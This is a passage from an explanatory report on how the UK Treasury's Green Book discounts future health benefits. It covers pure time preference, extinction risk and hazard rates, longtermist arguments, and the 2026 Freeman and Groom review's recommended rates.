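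Freeman and Groom also say that long projects now benefit from another adjustment. They subtract 0.5 percentage points from the risk-free rate because a society that might suffer a severe economic disaster has reason to save more. This happens to cancel δ exactly, but it does not answer the moral objection to δ, because someone who accepted the adjustment and also rejected δ would use a risk-free rate of 1.375% rather than 1.875%. The adjustment also gives no reason to lower the rate for QALYs. It depends on an extra pound doing more good when people are poor, whereas the Treasury assumed that a QALY does the same good whatever people's incomes.

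Searches did not find the Treasury's decision on the zero test.

### What the 1% for risk contained

L has been 1% since 2003, but its meaning has changed. The 2003 Green Book described it as the chance of an event devastating enough to eliminate, or at least radically alter, the returns from public projects. Its examples included wars, natural disasters and new technology that made a project obsolete. The 2018 edition added to L a small premium for benefits that rise and fall with incomes. By February 2026 the Treasury had dropped obsolescence from its examples.

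Freeman and Groom traced the original 1% to four studies. Three used individual death rates, including one that put the rate at 1.18% for 1975. The fourth used an estimate of the perceived risk that humanity would end within a century. These figures happened to be similar, but they measure different things, and the Treasury never stated how much each contributed to L.

The risk of extinction belongs in a discount rate for QALYs. A programme cannot improve anyone's health if nobody is alive, and an allowance for that possibility still gives full weight to later people if they exist. The size of this allowance is hard to set. A 1% yearly risk would mean that society would probably end within a century. The *Stern Review* used 0.1%, which one respondent to the 2026 survey described as "sort of pulled out of thin air". Freeman and Groom would leave a general extinction risk out of the rate, because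 its value is very uncertain and policy can change it.

Individual mortality does not belong in the discount rate. Freeman and Groom imagine two societies of constant size with the same wellbeing in every year. People die at 65 in the first and at 70 in the second, and a newborn immediately replaces each person who dies. A discount rate based on individual survival would put less weight on the future of the first society, even though the two have the same wellbeing and differ only in how soon new people replace those alive today.

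Including mortality in the discount rate for QALYs also risks counting deaths twice. An analyst who estimates the benefits of an anti-smoking campaign for teenagers normally allows for some of them dying of other causes before smoking would have made them ill. If the discount rate also includes 1% a year for mortality, it removes a further 26% of the benefit in year 30. Where an estimate leaves out deaths from other causes, the analyst should correct the estimate rather than raise the discount rate.

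Obsolescence also needs a separate estimate for each programme. A cure for lung cancer would reduce the health gained by preventing smoking, but a better drug for arthritis would not. New technology can also make earlier care more valuable, because a patient kept alive until a cure arrives may gain many more years than expected. A flat yearly discount cannot allow for both possibilities.

If δ were 0.5% and the only risk added to it were extinction, at the *Stern Review*'s 0.1%, the health rate would be 0.6%, and 100 QALYs in 30 years would count as 84. If δ were zero and the 0.1% remained, they would count as 97. The old health rate of 1.5% reduced them to 64, and more than half of that reduction came from risks that either belonged in the estimate of benefits or did not apply to QALYs.

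### Do health benefits rise and fall with the economy?

Freeman and Groom recommended keeping L at 1% but redefining it as a premium for systematic risk, which is the tendency of a project's benefits to be larger when the economy is doing well. The idea applies most clearly to money. Suppose consumption is equally likely to be 20% above or 20% below its expected level, and μ is 1. A project that pays £120 in the good case and £80 in the bad one has the same average payoff as a project that always pays £100, but it produces about 4% less wellbeing because more of the money arrives when people need it less.

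The size of this premium is uncertain. The standard economic model gives very low values, and Freeman and Groom could justify about 0.5% after adding the risk of rare disasters. Estimates from financial markets gave 1.9% for an average public project. The survey's median was 0.7%, though some respondents who typed 0.01 may have meant 1%. Freeman and Groom settled on 1%. Ten years earlier, in *Discounting for environmental accounts* (2016), they had also supported the Treasury's 1%, but said they did so on different grounds. It is a little suspicious that the number has stayed the same while the reasons for it keep changing.

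The amount of health a programme produces often depends little on the state of the economy. A hip replacement probably relieves as much pain in a recession as in a boom. But road safety measures may prevent more injuries when a strong economy brings heavier traffic, and mental health services may do more good when many people have lost their jobs.

The money value of health is more likely to follow the economy. Suppose a QALY is worth £50,000 at expected incomes and its value rises in proportion to income. It will be worth £60,000 if incomes are 20% higher and £40,000 if they are 20% lower. With μ at 1, the QALY brings the same wellbeing in both cases, because each pound does less good when incomes are higher and more when they are lower. The variation in its money value therefore doesn't justify a risk premium.

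This result does not depend on the particular numbers. When an extra pound does less good, the money value of a constant amount of wellbeing rises and the discount factor for money falls in proportion, so the two effects cancel. The discount rate for wellbeing therefore depends only on δ and the chance of extinction, not on growth, booms or slumps. Freeman and Groom make a related criticism of the old rule, which included a risk premium for consumption in a rate for wellbeing.

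Freeman and Groom's own method does not fully remove the problem. Uprating QALYs by the recommended wealth effect leaves an effective health rate of about 1.1%, as calculated earlier, of which only 0.5 points is δ. Nearly all of the rest arises because the 1% risk premium exceeds the half-point they subtract for disasters. For a QALY that always brings the same wellbeing, those two adjustments should cancel.

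Freeman and Groom defend a single premium because there is little good UK evidence on how the benefits of different public projects vary with the economy. They would allow an exception for projects that pay off mainly in bad times, such as preparation for pandemics. These would get a premium of −0.5% and a starting discount rate of 1.5%, the same figure as the old health rate but for a different reason. The lower rate makes sense for the economic losses these projects prevent, because money is worth more in a crisis. It is harder to justify for QALYs, since a life saved in a pandemic is worth no more than a life saved by routine vaccination.

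## What the rate implies for people far in the future

At a constant 1.5% a year, one QALY today counts the same as 4.4 QALYs in 100 years, about 1,700 in 500 years and 2.9 million in 1,000 years. The Treasury never used the rate over such long periods. Its health rate stepped down after year 30, and its calculations stopped at year 125. Extending the rate further tests its components as a general view of future wellbeing, although the Treasury used them for a narrower purpose.

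The table gives the number of future QALYs that count for as much as one QALY today:

| Years from now | Constant 1.5% | Old health schedule, with its last rate continued | Pure time preference (δ) alone, at 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 1,710 | 257 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 million | 53,000 | 147 |

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit pointed out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. The figure is about 37 billion. At the Green Book's 1.5% it is about 1,700, which is far less extreme but still hard to defend if a death in 500 years is as bad for the person who dies as a death next year.

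At a 1.5% discount rate, if humanity enjoyed the same wellbeing every year forever, that entire future would be worth about 67 years of present wellbeing. Everything after year 500 would contribute about two weeks of that total.

### The longtermist argument

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority of our time. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong form of it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), arguing that these effects are the most important consideration in the biggest decisions people now face. Toby Ord argues for giving priority to humanity's survival in *The Precipice* (2020), which has an appendix on discounting. The core of the argument has three premises:

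1. Wellbeing counts equally whenever it occurs.
2. The future may contain very many people.
3. Some present acts predictably make that future better or worse.

One of Greaves and MacAskill's more cautious estimates is 100 trillion future lives. They assume that 10 billion people live in each century and that humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species. On that estimate, raising humanity's chance of lasting that long by one in a billion would add 100,000 lives on average.

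A positive δ blocks the premise that wellbeing counts equally whenever it occurs. Suppose the 100 trillion lives begin at an even pace of 100 million a year. Here is what they count as today at different discount rates:

| Yearly rate | Reason for the rate | What 100 trillion lives count as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5% | Old standard rate | 2.9 billion |
| 1.5% | Old health rate | 6.7 billion |
| 0.5% | δ alone | 20 billion |
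| 0% | No discounting | 100 trillion |

With δ at 0.5%, the same one-in-a-billion improvement adds the equivalent of 20 lives instead of 100,000. People in the distant future count for almost nothing at this rate, however many of them there are and even if we can perfectly predict our effect on them.

The Treasury accepted part of the longtermist argument when it dropped the wealth effect for health, namely that higher future incomes are no reason to care less about future people's health. Ord makes the same distinction between money and wellbeing. But the Treasury kept δ, so it did not accept that a healthy year matters equally whenever it occurs. It also took no position on how many people will live in the future or how well anyone can predict effects on them. In the table, removing the wealth effect only raises the total from 2.9 billion to 6.7 billion.

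### Discounting for survival alone

Someone who rejects δ can still discount for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. Ord accepts this kind of discounting. It uses the hazard rate, the yearly probability that a catastrophe ends the stream of benefits. If the hazard rate is always h, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t, and the expected length of the future is about 1/h years.

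A constant extinction risk of 1% a year implies an expected future of about 100 years, with a 37% chance of surviving the first century. At 0.1%, the figure the *Stern Review* used, the expected future is 1,000 years. An official who believed that the Treasury's whole 1% risk term was extinction risk could care equally about every generation and still conclude that there will probably be few more.

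Nobody knows the hazard rate, and the uncertainty makes a large difference. Suppose there are even odds that it is 1% or 0.01%, and that it stays the same for ever. The average hazard is 0.505%, but averaging the hazards gives the wrong chance of survival. The right method is to work out the chance of survival in each case and then average those:

| Years | Survival at 1% | Survival at 0.01% | True chance with even odds | Chance at the average hazard | Constant hazard that gives the true chance |
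| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 74% | 99.7% | 87% | 86% | 0.47% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 68% | 60% | 0.39% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% | 48% | 8% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 45% | 0.6% | 0.08% |

The two methods nearly agree after 30 years, but after 500 years they give survival chances of 48% and 8%. The dangerous world would almost certainly have ended by then, so if anyone is alive, there is a 99% chance that they live in the safer one. The rate for discounting their wellbeing should therefore reflect the safer world's hazard. The expected length of the future is the average of 100 and 10,000 years, or 5,050 years, whereas using the average hazard would give about 200 years.

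The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about uncertain interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). Christian Gollier described a complication with money in *Maximizing the Expected Net Future Value as an Alternative Strategy to Gamma Discounting* (2004). If the interest rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 6%, averaging present values gives an effective rate of 1.7%, as in the earlier example. But £1 invested today would grow to either £2.70 or £339, and averaging those future values gives an effective rate of 5.3%. Economists have had to work out which average is appropriate. Survival is simpler, because the average of the two possible chances of survival is the overall chance of survival.

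The most optimistic scenario controls the result of the survival calculation, which is a weakness. A 1% chance that the hazard is only 0.0001% would add 10,000 years to the expected length of the future, and no data could show whether 1% is the right probability. Uncertainty is a good reason to use a falling rate, but officials cannot derive a reliable number for year 1,000 from it.

### When the danger continues

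High extinction risk might seem to make preventing extinction more valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that it can do the opposite, even if every generation counts equally. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same extinction risk, r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r)/r

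If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. Halving the risk for this century only, from 20% to 10%, raises that to 4.5. If r is 2%, the future is worth 49 centuries, and halving this century's risk raises that to 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases. Even removing this century's risk would gain only one century, because the risk returns to r in the next.

This is awkward for longtermists who stress how dangerous the present is. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. If the risk stayed at one in six per century and every such catastrophe meant extinction, humanity's expected future would be five centuries, far short of a million years.

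Ord thinks the risk will fall if humanity gets through the present period, which would make survival now worth much more. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the risk drops to 0.01% a year after this century. If it does, the future after this century would be worth about 100 centuries, and halving a 20% risk this century would gain an expected ten centuries. Allowing for the one in ten chance reduces the gain to one century, which is still twice the gain in Thorstad's simple model. Thorstad replies that predicting a large and lasting fall in risk requires strong evidence, and he finds the usual reasons for expecting one, such as the settlement of other planets, inadequate.

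His objection counts against the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value whatever happens later, but the benefit would still be large, though not astronomical. If 10 billion people live in each century, half a century of value is equivalent to 5 billion lives.

### Predicting the effects and paying for them

Most public programmes have no predictable effect on people 500 years from now. A campaign against teenage smoking prevents some early deaths, which changes who has children and when, and after several centuries its indirect effects may reach almost everybody. Nobody can tell whether those effects will be good or bad. The effects that an appraiser can estimate mostly end when the teenagers have died. Setting δ to zero would raise the value an appraisal gives to their health in old age, but would not add any benefits in 2500.

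Other effects may be predictable at first and then fade. Christian Tarsney models this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) by including a chance that later events cancel the difference an act would have made. If that chance is constant, it works like a discount rate. At 1% a year, an act would have only a 0.7% chance of still making its intended difference after 500 years. But the chance of cancellation depends on the act, so it can't justify one rate for everything.

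Greaves and MacAskill respond by looking for changes that last. The clearest example is extinction, which is permanent. Their argument is therefore more plausible for preventing the worst pandemics than for improving health in general. Its scope is also much narrower, because officials would still need evidence that a particular programme lowers the risk of extinction.

Another objection is that giving future people equal weight would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. This objection is stronger against longtermism than against ordinary saving, because if a one-in-a-billion improvement is worth 100,000 lives, almost any present sacrifice could seem justified. Greaves and MacAskill note that people could limit how much they give up and still spend that amount where it most helps the far future. But they also argue that personal interests count for less as the stakes rise, so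 it is not obvious that such a limit would hold.

Governments can avoid much of this problem when they consider catastrophes. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on prevention, for the sake of people alive today. They think voters would reject a policy based on strong longtermism because of the sacrifices it could require. For example, if a programme cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 69 million people in the UK by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 69,000 lives on average. At an illustrative £2m per life, that benefit is worth about £140 billion, without counting later generations.

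### The 2026 review's advice on long horizons

Freeman and Groom recommended that the new standard rate of 3% fall to 2.5% after year 30 and to 2.25% after year 75. They based this schedule on UK consumption from 1830 to 2025. The decline comes mainly from the possibility that the economy will enter a long period of slower growth, since ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and too short to justify much of a decline. Many of their survey respondents expected growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

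If the discount rate declines because growth slows, the weight given to future health depends as much on the schedule for uprating the money value of a QALY as on the schedule for discounting. Suppose officials follow the discount schedule and raise the value of a QALY by 2% every year. The effective discount rate for health then starts at about 1% and falls to about 0.25% after year 75, so 100 QALYs in year 125 count as 53, compared with 21 under the old health schedule. But slower growth should also slow the rise in what people will pay for health. If uprating falls by the same number of percentage points as the discount rate, the effective rate stays near 1% and the 100 QALYs count as 29.

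For effects beyond 125 years, Freeman and Groom recommended explicit welfare analysis, which means estimating how a project would change people's wellbeing over time, including through any effect on economic growth, instead of applying a standard table of discount rates. They recommended this mainly because small errors in the rate compound. A benefit 30 years away is worth 16% more at a rate of 1% than at 1.5%, and a benefit 500 years away is worth nearly 12 times as much. They suggested the same approach for nuclear decommissioning. For irreversible changes, they preferred methods that put a value on keeping options open.

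Explicit analysis would improve the estimates and make the ethical assumptions visible, but officials would still have to choose how much later wellbeing counts. Producing a single total would still require a value for δ.

The undiscounted timelines that Freeman and Groom recommend for projects affecting several generations make the most difference when harms are very distant, because a minister who sees only the present value could easily miss that the project harms anyone. For example, if a waste store leaks from year 201 and causes a loss of ten QALYs a year for 1,000 years, the undiscounted timeline shows a total loss of 10,000 QALYs. At a constant 1.5%, that loss counts as 34 QALYs, and with a limit of 125 years it would not count at all. At 0.5%, the rate for δ alone, it counts as about 730.

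### Why "social insurance" also gets 1.5%

Freeman and Groom propose an exceptional 1.5% rate for projects that pay off mainly in bad times, which they call social insurance. Examples include pandemic preparedness and measures to prevent the largest terrorist attacks. A department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualifies. The rate would fall to 1% after year 30 and 0.75% after year 75.

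This 1.5% has a different basis from the old health rate:

- Old health rate: 0.5% for δ + 1% for risk = 1.5%
- Social insurance rate: 2% for risk-free benefits − 0.5% for insurance value = 1.5%

Unlike the health rate, which applied to QALYs and left out the wealth effect, the social insurance rate applies to pounds, and its 2% still allows for people becoming richer. The subtraction reflects the extra good that money does in a disaster. In the earlier example, consumption is equally likely to be 20% above or below its expected level, and μ is 1. A project that pays £50 in the good case and £150 in the bad one pays £100 on average, but it is worth as much as a certain £110 because most of the money arrives when people need it more.

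The two rates also favour different programmes. An anti-smoking campaign qualified for 1.5% on its health benefits under the old rule, but it would not count as social insurance. Pandemic preparedness would get 1.5% on its economic benefits as well. Preventing £100m of losses in year 30 would have a present value of £64m, instead of £41m at the new standard rate.

Applying the social insurance rate to health as well would have the strange result that future QALYs count for more than present ones. If officials raised the money value of a QALY by 2% a year and discounted it at 1.5%, the effective rate would be about −0.5%. Saving 100 QALYs in a pandemic 30 years from now would count for about as much as saving 116 today, and saving them in year 125 would count for about as much as saving 334 today. It would be a mistake to use the full 2% for a disaster in which people are much poorer and can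 pay less for health.

The social insurance rate does not depend on the longtermist case for preventing pandemics either. It gives extra weight to money that reaches survivors when they are poor. If a pandemic killed everyone, no survivors would be left to help, and on the longtermist view the main loss would be all the future people who would never live. Officials would have to estimate that loss separately, with their own assumptions about δ and the hazard rate.

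According to the University of York, ministers did not accept three of the review's recommendations. The searches for this report did not show whether those three included the social insurance rate or the advice on horizons beyond 125 years.
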